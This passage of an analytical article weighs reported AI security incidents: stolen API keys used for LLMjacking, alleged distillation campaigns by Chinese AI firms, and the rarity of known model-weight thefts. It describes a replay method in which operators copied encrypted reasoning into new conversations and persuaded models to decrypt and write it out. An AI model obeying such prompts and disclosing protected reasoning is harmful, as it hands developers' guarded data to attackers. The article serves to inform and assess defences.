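The key worked only for models that anyone could pay to use, so the attacker saved money but gained no new capability. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without safeguards, which it protects more strictly. The theft of one of those keys would be much more serious, even if the attacker had access for only a day.

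Criminals often steal model access for money, a practice known as *LLMjacking*. Greig cites the security company Mandiant, which has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The size of the bill shows how much the thieves used a model, not how dangerous the model is.

### The distillation campaigns

Reports of distillation use many of the same words as reports of theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House warning about distillation, and Just Security writes of people "exfiltrating large volumes of data" through OpenAI's API. In both cases, the material taken was the output of a running model.

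The broadest accusation came in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used ordinary APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which conceal where a request comes from. According to the agencies, the companies' systems switched automatically to another route if a provider blocked one.

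The overall claim is plausible, and the developers' own reports support it, but some of the details need checking. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update of one of its models, but then the stated dates would be wrong. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so training on its answers is hard to describe as taking something OpenAI was protecting.

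OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* concerns *protected reasoning*, the record a model produces while working through a task, which OpenAI hides from customers. This record can be more useful for training a student model than the final answer, because the student can learn the steps. OpenAI encrypts the record and passes it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. In one method, the campaign's operators copied the encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

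CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes operators who persuaded a model that could read an encrypted block to reveal its contents. According to OpenAI, nobody broke the encryption, broke into a database or reached stored user conversations, though the headline could suggest that the encryption was broken.

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, from more than 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July. That averages no more than four requests per user, which would look harmless in any single account. The wording of the prompts helped OpenAI connect the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and it says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)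 describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. A limit on each account's usage might have slowed that campaign but would hardly have affected the one against OpenAI.

The number of requests also doesn't measure how much reasoning OpenAI lost. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. The method itself did work when independent researchers tested a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. They fed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

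It is less certain who was responsible. OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether all the operators worked together, and CyberScoop notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. In July, Moonshot denied creating K3 through distillation. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had sent it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had used a similar replay method to recover Claude's reasoning. Reports of a similar method and the same suspect from two companies are better evidence than a report from one, but both companies compete with Moonshot and neither has let outsiders examine its full records.

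Even complete server records would show only that answers left the provider's servers. To show that Moonshot trained K3 on them, investigators would need Moonshot's training data or distinctive traces in K3. Providers could try to plant such traces. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to vary the answers they give suspected distillers, make the style inconsistent, or switch those users to a weaker model without telling them. These measures could make the answers less useful for training. They could also give innocent customers worse results without explanation, so a company that uses them needs to wrongly suspect few customers.

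A provider can close the accounts, but the distiller keeps every answer already collected. The campaigns don't show how well the American or Chinese models can carry out cyberattacks. Direct tests, such as those that AISI and CAISI ran on K3, are much better evidence of that.

### The verdicts

Nobody has reported a theft of weights in any of these cases, though the description of the Fireworks break-ins is too vague to rule it out.

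| Incident | What outsiders got | Route | Can the owner withdraw it? | What it shows about attack capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos draft, March | A description of a model | Open data store | No | Nothing beyond Anthropic's own claim |
| Claude Code, March | Source code of a scaffold | Packaging error | No | Nothing |
| METR's key, March | Use of public models | App with a faulty log-in | Yes, by cancelling the key | Nothing |
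| Mythos Preview, April | Use of a restricted model | Vendor's system | Yes, by closing the route | Nothing, since the group reportedly attacked no one |
| Distillation, since 2024 | Answers, and in some cases hidden reasoning | Fraudulent accounts and intermediaries | Only future access | Nothing directly |
| Fireworks, October | Credentials, customer data and unspecified AI data | Break-ins, one through a cloud provider | Credentials only | Nothing |

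### How often thieves take weights

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. Besides the LLaMA leak in 2023, they include the theft from NovelAI, a small company whose image-generation models and source code spread online after a break-in in October 2022. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, which an employee of an early customer had leaked.

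All three cases became known because someone made the files public. A spy would have no reason to do that. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of all thefts, because they leave out anyone who kept quiet.

The lack of known thefts by spies would mean more if outsiders usually learned about such thefts. Suppose, with invented figures, that there had been five. If the public learned of half of all such thefts, the chance that all five would stay hidden would be about 3%. If it learned of only one in ten, the chance would be 59%. The one-in-ten rate may be closer to the truth, given how long advanced attackers stay hidden and how few victims are required to report a theft. A company might also discover a theft and decide not to announce it.

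There are also good reasons to think weight theft really is rare. Weights are large and leading developers restrict access to them, while open-weight models and distillation offer easier ways to get much of the benefit. A company that published a model built on stolen weights would risk the owner proving the theft with a provenance test. The distillation campaigns are also modest evidence of this, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have little need to send Anthropic millions of requests through fraudulent accounts.

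That argument is stronger for companies than for governments. An intelligence service could steal weights for its own use and never share them with Moonshot or DeepSeek. A company that had stolen one model might also distil its successor. Commercial developers probably haven't built their published models on stolen frontier weights, but outsiders can't tell whether a state has secretly taken some.

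Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House's select committee on China, has written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. He also asked what defences they had. Alper reported on the letters around 1 October 2026. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and none seems to have published a reply since.

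A reply that reported no thefts would mean little without the company's results from staged thefts, so Khanna could usefully ask for those too.
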